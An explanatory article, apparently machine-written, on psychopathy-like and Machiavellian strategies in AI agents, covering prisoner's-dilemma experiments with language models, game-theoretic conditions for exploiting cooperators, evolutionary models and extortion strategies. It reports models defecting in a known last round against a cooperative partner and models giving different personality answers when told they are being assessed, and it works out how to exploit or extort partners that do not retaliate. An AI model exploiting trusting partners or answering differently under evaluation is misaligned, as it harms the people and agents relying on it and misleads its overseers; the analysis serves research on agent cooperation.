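# Psychopathy-like and Machiavellian strategies in AI agents: when self-gain overrides cooperation

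## What psychopathy-like and Machiavellian mean for an AI agent in a game

Psychopathy-like and Machiavellian strategies are two ways an AI agent can profit from a cooperating partner. Both terms come from personality psychology. When applied to AI agents, they describe behavior, and it is an open question whether anything like a personality lies behind it.

One example is a ten-round game in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect in each round. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if only one defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 language models play this game and 37 others. Some of their opponents were simple programs, including one that always cooperates. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which played only against such programs, cooperated in 87% of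 first rounds and in more than half of the games in every round up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. If it cooperates for nine rounds against the program that always cooperates, each side has 27 points, and its defection in the tenth makes the final score 32 to 27. The prompt had announced the number of rounds, and the model always defected in the last one, when its partner could no longer respond.

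### The agent and its prompt

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of writing to continue text. Its developer then trains it further to be useful and to behave in certain ways. A language-model agent is such a model inside a loop of ordinary software. The software writes a prompt that describes a situation, the model returns text, and the software reads a decision out of that text and writes the result into the next prompt. Affonso's prompts contain the rules, the moves of both sides so far, and a question asking for the next choice. The model has no other record of the match.

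The agent's goal is usually a sentence in the prompt. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, instructs each agent to "maximize your total points". The prompt also lists the other player's points, but they are not part of the goal. The model gives a percentage for each action, and the software draws the move using those percentages. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used a similar setup for its tournaments. Agents received the payoffs, the history, the chance that the match would end and the goal of maximizing total score, and returned a short rationale followed by a single letter, C or D.

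### The prisoner's dilemma and its relatives

All three studies use the prisoner's dilemma. The standard case from here on uses the payoffs in *CoopEval* because they are smaller than Affonso's and easier to calculate with. The agent's points come first in each cell.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma because of how its payoffs compare; their exact sizes and the names of the moves don't matter. Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026), in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, list four conditions. Defecting alone must yield more than mutual cooperation, which must yield more than mutual defection, which must yield more than cooperating alone (3 > 2 > 1 > 0). Two rounds of mutual cooperation must also yield a player more than one round as exploiter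 and one as victim (2 × 2 > 3 + 0), because otherwise the players could do just as well by taking turns exploiting each other.

In either column of the table, defecting earns the agent 1 point more than cooperating and its partner 2 points less. Defection is therefore strictly dominant, meaning that it gives a player a higher payoff than cooperation whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, and it gives each player 1 point, whereas mutual cooperation would give each 2. That makes the game a social dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate.

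This reasoning applies to one-shot play, a single round between players who will not meet again. In repeated play, a partner can respond to a defection in later rounds. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human players cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when their partners changed.

If everyone knows which round of a repeated game is the last, a self-interested player defects in it, as in a one-shot game. The round before then has no future cooperation to protect, so the player defects there too, and so on back to the first round. Experimenters avoid this by having the game continue after each round with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. Tewolde and colleagues state in the prompt that δ is 0.8, which implies an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 rounds. To reduce the role of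 luck, they actually run fifteen rounds and weight each by the probability that play would have reached it. Payne and Alloui-Cros instead report the probability that the game ends after each round. Their values of 10%, 25% and 75% correspond to a δ of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. In *CoopEval*'s version, three players each hold one unit and may put it into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.5 and the players share it equally, so every unit contributed returns half a unit to each of them. Each player ends with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do. A player who keeps its unit while the other two contribute, which economists call free-riding, ends with 2 and leaves them with 1 each.

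### From personality traits to strategies

The psychologists Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams introduced the term "Dark Triad" in 2002 for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. These are subclinical traits, which vary among ordinary people and do not amount to a diagnosis. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, describe their common core as a tendency to maximize one's own benefit while disregarding, accepting or provoking harm to others. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, distinguish the three traits by how this tendency appears. Machiavellianism involves strategic manipulation, lying and the pursuit of long-term personal gain. Psychopathy involves impulsivity, low empathy and antisocial behaviour. Narcissism involves grandiosity, entitlement and a need for flattery. It has no obvious counterpart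 in a game for points because it concerns status more than payoffs.

Empathy has a cognitive part, the ability to infer what another person feels or will do, and an affective part, the capacity to share the feeling and respond to it. Lulla and colleagues warn that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on the cognitive part. An agent that can predict when others are vulnerable, but has nothing that corresponds to sharing their distress, could use its predictions to manipulate them.

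Suppose an agent values each of its partner's points at a fraction w of one of its own. When it cooperates, it gives up 1 point and its partner gains 2, so cooperation is worthwhile even in a single round if w is above one half. Affective empathy acts roughly like a positive w. Cognitive empathy helps the agent predict its partner's next move but doesn't change w. A prompt that asks the agent to consider only its own points sets w to zero, so defection under that prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks any capacity for concern.

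Only an agent's moves can be observed in a game, so both traits have to be defined as rules for choosing moves. An agent with a psychopathy-like strategy takes any available immediate gain, regardless of the effect on its partner or its own later losses. In the prisoner's dilemma, it defects in every round. An agent with a Machiavellian strategy cooperates while doing so benefits it, and exploits its partner when the gain exceeds the expected loss from retaliation. It therefore has to predict its partner's behavior, which the psychopathy-like agent doesn't need to do.

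Two cooperative strategies serve as comparisons. An unconditional cooperator always cooperates, while a conditional cooperator cooperates as long as its partner does and otherwise retaliates. The best-known conditional cooperator is tit-for-tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's previous move.

| Agent's strategy | Partner always cooperates | Partner retaliates, many rounds likely | Known last round, after mutual cooperation |
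|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy-like | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Machiavellian | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Conditional cooperator | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Unconditional cooperator | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The psychopathy-like and Machiavellian strategies look the same until a partner retaliates. Unconditional and conditional cooperators are also hard to tell apart if no partner defects on them. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, the model Qwen cooperated in every round, with both fixed and changing partners. That looks like unconditional cooperation, but a conditional cooperator would have done the same if its partners never defected.

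In a game where only points count, a Machiavellian strategy is largely ordinary rational self-interest. Payne and Alloui-Cros use the word "Machiavellian" for Google's Gemini partly in admiration, because the model adapted to conditions that ruined a more trusting rival. The label adds that the partner does well only while it can retaliate. The psychopathy label needs more caution, because when Balbuena and colleagues had students play for money, those who scored high on psychopathy did not defect more often overall.

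### Telling exploitation from other defection

Defection covers every choice that benefits oneself and harms the other player, including retaliation. Exploitation is the narrower case of defecting, for one's own gain, against a partner who is cooperating or has kept its word. An overall defection rate counts both retaliation and exploitation, so it can rank an agent that only retaliates as worse than one that exploits. Over ten rounds against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat defects nine times, a rate of 90%, without exploiting anyone. An agent that cooperates with a faithful partner for nine rounds and defects in the tenth has a defection rate of 10%, but its defection is exploitation.

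Payne and Alloui-Cros get closer by calculating how often an agent cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous round: both cooperated, only the partner defected, only the agent defected, or both defected. In the tournament where matches had a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash defected in 23% of all its moves but only 2% of those after mutual cooperation. But after defecting alone, it defected again 87% of the time, compared with 44% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

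That 87% may include both repeated exploitation of a partner that kept cooperating and continued punishment of one that defected earlier but has since returned to cooperation. The defection rate after mutual cooperation is less ambiguous, but it can't be measured for an agent that defects from the first round, because that agent never reaches mutual cooperation. Playing the agent against a partner that always cooperates produces data for such agents too, and because the partner never defects, every defection by the agent counts as unprovoked.

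Readers cannot always make these distinctions from published figures. Affonso reports how often a model cooperates after its partner cooperated, regardless of the model's own last move, so the figure combines rounds after mutual cooperation with rounds after a successful defection. Balbuena and colleagues set their payoffs so that taking turns at exploiting earns exactly as much as steady cooperation, so a defection after mutual cooperation may be the start of turn-taking. In a public goods game, an agent that stops contributing in order to punish one free-rider also hurts whoever is still contributing. Withholding contributions in that game is clearly exploitation only when all the other players have been contributing.

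### Three explanations of an exploiting agent

An agent that defects against an unconditional cooperator may be following its instructions, acting on a disposition from training, or imitating text about such games. A company can rewrite an instruction in a minute, but it cannot see a disposition by reading the prompt. If the agent is imitating game-theory texts, the company might learn little from the game about how the same model will behave in a real purchase.

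The simplest explanation is that the agent is following instructions. Tewolde and colleagues point out that their games are true dilemmas only if points capture everything a player cares about, so their prompt tells the agent to pursue points. An agent that then exploits a helpless partner is doing what it was told. A direct test would be to give the same model a different goal. Affonso planned such variations but did not run them at scale. Still, instructions cannot explain why models differ under the same prompt. In Affonso's data, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Comparing these rates is slightly unfair because the two models met different sets of opponents, but there is still a large gap in how they responded to cooperation. After a partner had cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1% of the time and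 Claude Opus 4.6 92.8%.

Differences of that size point to training. Affonso finds that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation does. This is a correlation, as Affonso concedes, and it can't show which part of training is responsible. The tendency also isn't stable within a company. From one generation to the next, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash line. A real disposition should also survive a change of wording, but Popa and colleagues found that most of the seven models they tested gave less Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic answers when the prompt described an assessment for a job. They attribute such answers to training data and prompting rather than genuine traits. Their evidence concerns answers to test questions, though, and a model's moves in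 a game could be steadier than its self-description.

Imitation is the hardest of the three to rule out. Many textbooks cover the prisoner's dilemma, so a model's training text is likely to include both tit-for-tat and the advice to defect in the last round. Tewolde and colleagues hide the name of the game and call the actions A0 and A1 to discourage recall. Their models still did best in the prisoner's dilemma, which they suspect is because the game is simple or appears often in the training text. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that recall could not have carried their models far, because the length of each match was uncertain and some opponents were other language models, a pairing with no literature to copy. They also note that models which had presumably absorbed the same literature played differently. This second argument is stronger, because uncertain length does little to prevent imitation.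 "Defect when the future is short" is textbook advice, and a model that had merely absorbed it could produce Gemini's drop to 2% cooperation when the chance of the match ending rose to 75%. A sharper test would put the same payoffs into a story that resembles no published game and check whether the behavior persists, as it should if it comes from a disposition rather than imitation.

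## Theory: when exploiting a cooperative partner pays

An agent's defections are easier to interpret when compared with the choices of a player that wants only points and calculates correctly. In a single round of the standard game, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, such a player defects, so it exploits any cooperative partner it plays for only one round. Repetition changes this only if the partner's later moves depend on the player's current move and enough of the game remains for those later moves to matter.

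### A known last round

Suppose the game lasts ten rounds, both players know this, and the partner uses tit-for-tat. Cooperating throughout earns 20 points. Defecting only in the tenth round earns 9 × 2 + 3 = 21, since the partner has no later round in which to respond. Defecting in the ninth round as well earns 8 × 2 + 3 + 1 = 20, so it is best to defect only in the tenth.

But the partner can make the same calculation. A player who cooperates through the ninth round and then meets mutual defection earns 9 × 2 + 1 = 19 points, while one who defects a round earlier earns 20. The same comparison then applies to each earlier round. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and two players who follow it to the first round end with 10 points each instead of the 20 they would earn by cooperating throughout.

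The backward-induction argument for defecting requires stronger assumptions in earlier rounds. To defect in the ninth round of ten, a player only has to expect defection in the tenth, but to defect in the first, it has to expect its partner to have worked through the whole chain of reasoning. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts the mathematician John Nash's explanation that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. Simple programs may not even be able to tell when they have reached the last round, because, as García and van Veelen (2018) point out in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a program needs enough internal states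 to count the rounds.

Affonso's prompts removed that obstacle. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro's play fits the first step of backward induction much better than the full argument.

### An unknown end and a partner who retaliates

Now suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, and the partner uses grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. No partner can punish a defection more harshly, so if cooperating against grim trigger doesn't give a higher expected payoff than defecting, it won't against milder retaliation either.

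A round that lies n rounds ahead takes place with probability δⁿ. A player who always cooperates with a grim partner therefore expects

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ),

and a player who always defects expects 3 points once and 1 point in every later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both payoffs by 1 − δ shows that cooperation does at least as well as defection when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.8, cooperation earns 10 and defection 7. At δ = 0.4, cooperation earns 3.33 and defection 3.67.

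A defection gains 1 point immediately and loses 1 point in every round that follows. The expected number of further rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which is four at δ = 0.8 and two thirds at δ = 0.4. Waiting for a better moment to defect doesn't help, because the expected number of further rounds is the same after fifty rounds of cooperation as at the start. This is the main difference from a game with a known end, where fewer rounds remain as play goes on.

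*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives the threshold for any prisoner's dilemma as g/(1 + g), where g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In the standard game g is 1, so the threshold is 0.5. If a lone defector earned 3.5 points instead of 3, g would be 1.5 and the threshold would rise to 0.6. Payne and Alloui-Cros used two continuation probabilities above the standard game's threshold (0.9 and 0.75) and one well below it (0.25).

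When δ is above the threshold, the psychopathy-like strategy earns less against a retaliator than cooperation would. At δ = 0.8, it earns 7 points instead of 10. A Machiavellian player cooperates with the same partner for purely selfish reasons, and its moves are the same as those of a player who cares about the partner.

### Partners who do not retaliate, or forgive too easily

An unconditional cooperator has no such protection at any δ. Always defecting against it earns 3/(1 − δ) and leaves it with nothing, while always cooperating earns 2/(1 − δ).

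| δ | Cooperate with grim | Defect against grim | Cooperate with unconditional cooperator | Defect against unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.33 | 3.67 | 3.33 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 15 |

A longer relationship protects a partner that retaliates but hurts one that always cooperates, because the exploiter's expected gain from the unconditional cooperator grows from 1.67 points at δ = 0.4 to 5 points at δ = 0.8. An agent that cooperates with Affonso's always-cooperating program in nine of ten rounds therefore exploits it much less than it could, earning 32 points when constant defection would have earned 50.

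In practice a player may not know which kind of partner it has. Suppose δ is 0.8, a share q of the population cooperates unconditionally, and everyone else uses grim trigger. Always cooperating earns 10 against anyone. Always defecting earns 15 against the unconditional cooperators and 7 against the rest, so on average

15q + 7(1 − q) = 7 + 8q.

This exceeds 10 once q is above 3/8. Below that share, the retaliators protect the unconditional cooperators, because an exploiter can't tell the two apart. Above it, exploitation is the better strategy against the population as a whole, and the retaliators suffer too, because each loses the first round to every exploiter it meets and gets only mutual defection afterwards. An agent that never retaliates therefore makes other cooperative agents worse off.

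The same number limits how forgiving a single agent can be. Suppose an agent plays a version of tit-for-tat that still cooperates with probability f after a defection. Defecting against it gains 1 point now but lowers the chance that it cooperates in the next round by 1 − f, and that cooperation is worth 2 points. With δ at 0.8, the expected loss is 0.8 × 2 × (1 − f), which is less than the 1-point gain when f is above 3/8. The limit rises to 0.44 at δ = 0.9 and falls to zero at δ = 0.5, where any forgiveness makes defection the better choice.

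Some forgiveness is still useful because players make mistakes. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) describes how two tit-for-tat players can fall into a long exchange of retaliation after one defects by accident. Forgiving one defection in four, for example, would end such exchanges sooner and still deter a deliberate exploiter at δ = 0.8, but forgiving half of them would not deter the exploiter.

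Forgiveness also reduces the points a player risks by testing a partner. In a mixed population with tit-for-tat players instead of grim players, a Machiavellian player can defect once, cooperate in the second round, and watch what its partner does in that round. If the partner retaliates, the player goes back to cooperating for good. Tit-for-tat partners then do the same, and the player ends with 9.4 points, slightly less than the 10 it would get by always cooperating. If the partner doesn't retaliate, the player exploits it from the third round on and ends with 14.2. On average, this test earns more than always cooperating once unconditional cooperators make up more than 1/8 of the population, a third of the share that constant defection requires. The test would lose many more points against a grim partner, who would never return to cooperation.

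### Many equilibria, including permanent defection

A high δ makes cooperation possible but does not rule out defection. At δ = 0.8, two grim players are in a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by switching strategies. Two permanent defectors are also in equilibrium, because each cooperative move against a partner who always defects earns 0 instead of 1 and does not change the partner's later moves.

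The folk theorem generalizes this result. If δ is high enough, any average payoffs that the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it would get from mutual defection, which is 1 point per round with the standard payoffs. These averages can be quite unequal. For example, if one player defects in every third round while the other always cooperates, they average 2.33 and 1.33 points. The exploited player still does better than it would under mutual defection, so with δ close enough to 1, the threat of permanent defection can keep it cooperating. Extortion strategies, the subject of the next section, enforce unequal divisions of this kind.

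Whether cooperation is the best choice depends on what a player expects from its partner. Suppose δ is 0.8 and the partner plays grim trigger with probability p and constant defection with probability 1 − p. Playing grim trigger earns 10p + 4(1 − p), and constant defection earns 7p + 5(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 1/4. A player who thinks that fewer than one partner in four will reciprocate should therefore defect from the start, even if it would prefer mutual cooperation. An observer could not distinguish this player from a psychopathy-like one by its behaviour. If its partner happens to be cooperating, its first defection counts as exploitation under the behavioural definition, although the player defects because it is pessimistic about its partner.

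### Why exploiters do best when they are rare

Because there were so many equilibria, researchers ran contests between strategies to see which would win. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had every program play every other. Matches in the first tournament lasted two hundred rounds. Tit-for-tat won both that tournament and a second one. Axelrod attributed success to four properties, which *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) lists as niceness (never defecting first), retaliation, forgiveness and clarity.

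García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, argue that tit-for-tat owed its success to the field it played in, and so dispute the common reading that its success proves nice strategies win. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent within a match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It wins on total points, and only if enough of the other entrants reward cooperation and not too many are easily exploited by other strategies. By the arithmetic above, a program that always defects would come first in a field of unconditional cooperators and grim players if more than 3/8 of them were unconditional cooperators.

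Replicator dynamics describe what happens when the field itself changes. In this model of a population, strategies that earn more than average become more common. If x is the share of players using a strategy, f their payoff and f̄ the average payoff in the population, the rate of change is

dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

In biology, this growth comes from having more offspring. Among AI agents, it could come from companies replacing low-earning agents with copies of higher-earning ones. Each row below shows what one of three strategies earns at δ = 0.8.

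| | Against unconditional cooperator | Against grim | Against permanent defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Permanent defector | 15 | 7 | 5 |

A lone defector among unconditional cooperators earns 15 points. When defectors make up 90% of the population, each earns only 6 because it mostly meets other defectors. Defectors therefore earn the most when they are rare, but this alone does not keep them rare. The remaining cooperators earn only 1 point each, so defectors keep spreading until no cooperators are left.

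Retaliators can stop exploitation from spreading. Suppose exploitation has reduced the unconditional cooperators to 5% of a population, with 45% grim players and 50% defectors. The defectors now earn 6.4, the grim players 7 and the unconditional cooperators 5. The defectors begin to decline because they have few unconditional cooperators left to exploit. If the grim players had been much rarer, they would have died out along with the unconditional cooperators.

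This recovery doesn't last. Once the defectors are gone, unconditional cooperators and retaliators earn the same 10 points, so selection no longer favours retaliation. Chance can then raise the share of unconditional cooperators until defectors can invade again. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) describes this sequence for tit-for-tat. Occasional mistakes speed it up, because tit-for-tat players lose points in rounds of mutual retaliation, which unconditional cooperators avoid. García and van Veelen show that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game is vulnerable in a similar way, because some seemingly harmless strategy can spread by chance and allow in another that could not have invaded by itself. They conclude that greater cognitive sophistication would not end the cycles.

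How much cooperation such a model produces also depends on which strategies the modeller includes. García and Traulsen found that models limited to the three commonly used strategies of unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and permanent defection overstate cooperation, compared with a model that contains every strategy responding to the partner's last move. They raise the same concern about artificial agents, since a group that is stable on its own may meet agents with a different design that deviate in ways nobody considered.

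### Evolutionary accounts of psychopathy

Some researchers have explained the persistence of psychopathy among people by frequency dependence, meaning that a strategy's success depends on how common it is. In *The sociobiology of sociopathy*, Mealey (1995) proposed that selection maintains a small share of cheaters in a mostly cooperative population. Her term "sociopath" includes psychopaths. She argued that emotions such as guilt, shame and empathy lead people to cooperate even when they would gain more in the short term by defecting. Visible signs of these emotions help others judge whom to trust, so someone who displays the signs without having the emotions can exploit that trust. As cheaters become more common, others get better at spotting them and the cheaters gain less. Mealey distinguished primary sociopaths, whose genes dispose them to a single antisocial strategy, from secondary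 sociopaths, who develop such a strategy in response to their environment.

*Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, and mixed-strategy evolutionary equilibria* (1995), a commentary published with the article, objected that Mealey had chosen the wrong game. The objection is a good one, because exploiters in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma earn more than cooperators however common exploiters are, so nothing stops their share from growing past a low level. The commentary proposed a many-player version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the worst outcome occurs if neither swerves.

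The standard payoffs become a game of Chicken if the two lowest are swapped, so that mutual defection earns 0 and cooperating alone earns 1. When a share x of the population exploits, an exploiter earns 3(1 − x) and a cooperator earns 2(1 − x) + x = 2 − x. These are equal at x = 1/2. Below that share, exploiters earn more than cooperators and become more common. Above it, they meet each other so often that they earn less, and their share falls. The stable share depends on the payoffs, and would be about 3% if a lone exploiter earned 2.03 points instead of 3.

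Colman and Wilson (1997), in *Antisocial personality disorder*, developed a model of this type with replicator dynamics. They found that the antisocial share of the population has to be low when an exploiter gains much less than the cooperator loses. They also concluded that if people take up antisocial behaviour because it benefits them, locking up more antisocial individuals lets others take their place, and the population returns to its old equilibrium. The same would apply to removing exploitative AI agents one at a time from a market with such payoffs, unless the removals changed the payoff from exploitation.

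Colman and Wilson could match the known prevalence of psychopathy with suitable payoffs, but this match is weak evidence for their model because other payoffs would produce almost any prevalence. The payoffs also balance in the same way whether 3% of people always exploit or everyone exploits 3% of the time, and the model describes a psychopathic type only in the first case.

Researchers disagree mainly about whether such a type exists. *Differentiating Antisocial Personality Disorder, Psychopathy, and Sociopathy* (2008) argues that psychopaths may be a distinct class that makes up a stable proportion of any population. Ene, Wong and Salali (2022), in *Is it good to be bad?*, accept that psychopathy's prevalence of around 1–3% and psychopaths' talent for deception fit the cheater account. But they note that psychopathic traits vary continuously across the population, and that genes seem to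 make people vulnerable to psychopathy rather than cause it directly. Humans also adapt their behaviour to circumstances, whereas the clearest examples of fixed cheater types come from animals such as the bluegill sunfish, in which small "sneaker" males mate without investing in parental care.

Crusio also objected to Mealey's two types on logical grounds. In *The sociopathy of sociobiology* (1995), he argued that one trait in one population cannot have two different evolutionarily stable strategies, and that if heritability is about 0.6, the environment explains not much less of the variation than genes do. In *The sociobiology of sociopathy: An alternative hypothesis* (2004), he argued that at least one other hypothesis explains her data equally well. The biology therefore remains unsettled. Only the payoff arithmetic carries over to AI agents, and it does not require them to have a personality.

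### From equilibrium to a particular agent

In experiments, people cooperate more often when a cooperative equilibrium exists, but its existence doesn't reliably predict cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 participants played a series of repeated games and could learn from experience. By the seventh game, 49% cooperated in the first round when the payoffs and δ allowed a cooperative equilibrium, compared with 14% when they did not.

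A stricter condition did only slightly better. It requires grim trigger to be the better choice for a player who thinks its partner is equally likely to use grim trigger or always defect. With the standard payoffs, this raises the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3. In experiments that met the condition, 56% of participants cooperated in the first round of the seventh game, but the rate varied widely between experiments.

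Experience also had a strong effect. The gap in cooperation between settings with and without a cooperative equilibrium grew from 17 percentage points in the first game to 35 by the seventh, mainly because people stopped cooperating where cooperation could not last. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, report the same decline in their own experiment. A language-model agent that starts each match with only its prompt cannot learn from earlier matches in this way, so its expectations about partners have to come from training or the prompt.

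A model's goals may also differ from the points in the table, for instance if it gives enough weight to its partner's points. In Affonso's ten-round games, full backward induction predicts no cooperation from any model, but the models ranged from almost never cooperating to cooperating in most rounds.

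## Theory: extortion, or taking the larger share of the gains from cooperation

The folk theorem allows unequal divisions of the gains from cooperation, but both players have to expect the division and the threat that enforces it. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows that one player can set the ratio of the two players' gains alone, using a rule that depends only on the previous round.

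Mutual defection gives each player 1 point per round in the standard game, so a player's surplus is its average score per round minus 1. An extortion strategy holds the extortioner's surplus at a fixed multiple of the partner's, whatever the partner does. "Extortion" is a technical term here. The extortioner sends no threats, and its moves can look like those of a slightly unreliable conditional cooperator.

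### Four probabilities and one equation

A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the agent's own move listed first. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). The strategy (5/7, 0, 5/7, 0) extorts with a factor of 3. It cooperates with probability 5/7 after the partner has cooperated and never after the partner has defected.

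| Last round (agent, partner) | Agent's surplus | Partner's surplus | Agent's surplus minus 3 × partner's | Chance that agent cooperates next | Change from its last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 1 | 1 | −2 | 5/7 | −2/7 |
| C, D | −1 | 2 | −7 | 0 | −1 |
| D, C | 2 | −1 | 5 | 5/7 | +5/7 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column, which counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, equals one seventh of the fourth column in every row. The agent's chance of cooperating always lies between 0 and 1, so the expected changes in the last column can't add up to a rise or fall of more than 1 over a whole match. Their average per round therefore approaches zero as the match gets longer. The average of the fourth column must then approach zero too, which means that in the long run the agent's average surplus is three times the partner's. The partner's choices affect how often each row comes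 up, but the one-seventh ratio holds in every row.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2018), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, prove the general result in this way. If the agent's four probabilities make the change in its cooperation equal to α times its own payoff plus β times the partner's plus γ in every row, the long-run average payoffs π satisfy

απ(agent) + βπ(partner) + γ = 0.

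In the example, α is 1/7, β is −3/7 and γ is 2/7, so π(agent) − 1 = 3(π(partner) − 1). Press and Dyson's own proof used determinants, and the strategies that satisfy the equation are called zero-determinant strategies.

Some zero-determinant strategies, called equalizers, fix the partner's payoff. Tit-for-tat that forgives half of all defections is an equalizer in the standard game. A partner who cooperates loses 1 point but raises its chance of a 2-point benefit by one half. The loss and the expected gain cancel, so the partner averages 2 points whatever it does. For games that may end after any round, Ichinose and Masuda (2018) proved in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* that a player can enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs only with a zero-determinant strategy or by cooperating with the same probability in every round.

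### Why a self-interested partner gives in

Each time the extortioner's partner cooperates, it gives up 1 point and gets a 5/7 chance that the extortioner will cooperate in the next round, which is worth 2 points to the partner. The expected return is 10/7 points, a net gain of 3/7, so the partner does best by cooperating in every round. The extortioner then averages 5/7 × 2 + 2/7 × 3 = 16/7, or about 2.29 points, and the partner averages 5/7 × 2 = 10/7, or about 1.43. Their surpluses are 9/7 and 3/7.

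The partner doesn't have to understand the extortioner's strategy. Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2022), in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, proved that a player who keeps changing its strategy in whatever way raises its own average payoff ends up cooperating fully with an extortioner. This holds for any initial strategy, and also when future rounds count for less than the present one.

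By their equations, an extortion factor of 3 in the standard game requires a continuation probability δ of at least 5/7, while cooperation with a grim partner requires at least 1/2. At δ = 0.8, the extortioner defects in the first round and then responds to cooperation by cooperating with probability 25/28. Against a partner that always cooperates, it earns an expected 11.4 points over the whole match, and the partner earns 7.1. Mutual cooperation would give each 10.

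A higher factor brings the extortioner surprisingly little:

| Factor | Chance of answering cooperation with cooperation | Extortioner's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 5/7 | 2.29 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 4/7 | 2.43 | 1.14 |

The extortioner's average stays below 2.5 at any extortion factor, because it has to reciprocate more than half of the partner's cooperative moves to make cooperating worthwhile for the partner. As the factor rises, the partner has less reason to cooperate.

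Against a partner who never reacts, plain defection beats extortion, earning 3 points per round instead of 2.29. Once an extortioner's partner has learned to cooperate in every round, the partner looks exactly like an unconditional cooperator, so an extortioner that recalculates its best strategy will switch to permanent defection. The partner then has no reason to keep cooperating. The extortioner must therefore stick to its strategy, and a Machiavellian agent can do this only if it foresees how the partner would respond to the switch.

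A partner who understands the strategy can also stop cooperating until the extortioner offers better terms, which Press and Dyson compared to rejecting an unfair offer in an ultimatum game. This lowers the partner's score by 3/7 of a point per round and the extortioner's by 9/7, but it only helps the partner if the extortioner can change its strategy.

### Extortioners in a population

When two extortioners with a factor of 3 meet, each one's surplus must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so the pair ends in mutual defection. The same happens when an extortioner meets tit-for-tat. An extortioner gains only from partners who cooperate more readily than it does.

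Choosing between extortion and full cooperation is like playing Chicken. When an extortioner meets a cooperator, the extortioner gets 16/7 and the cooperator gets 10/7. Two cooperators get 2 each, and two extortioners get 1 each. By Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's formula, a population could settle at 40% extortioners and 60% unconditional cooperators. But tit-for-tat, permanent defection and "win-stay, lose-shift" can each invade this mixture. A win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates only if both players made the same move in the previous round.

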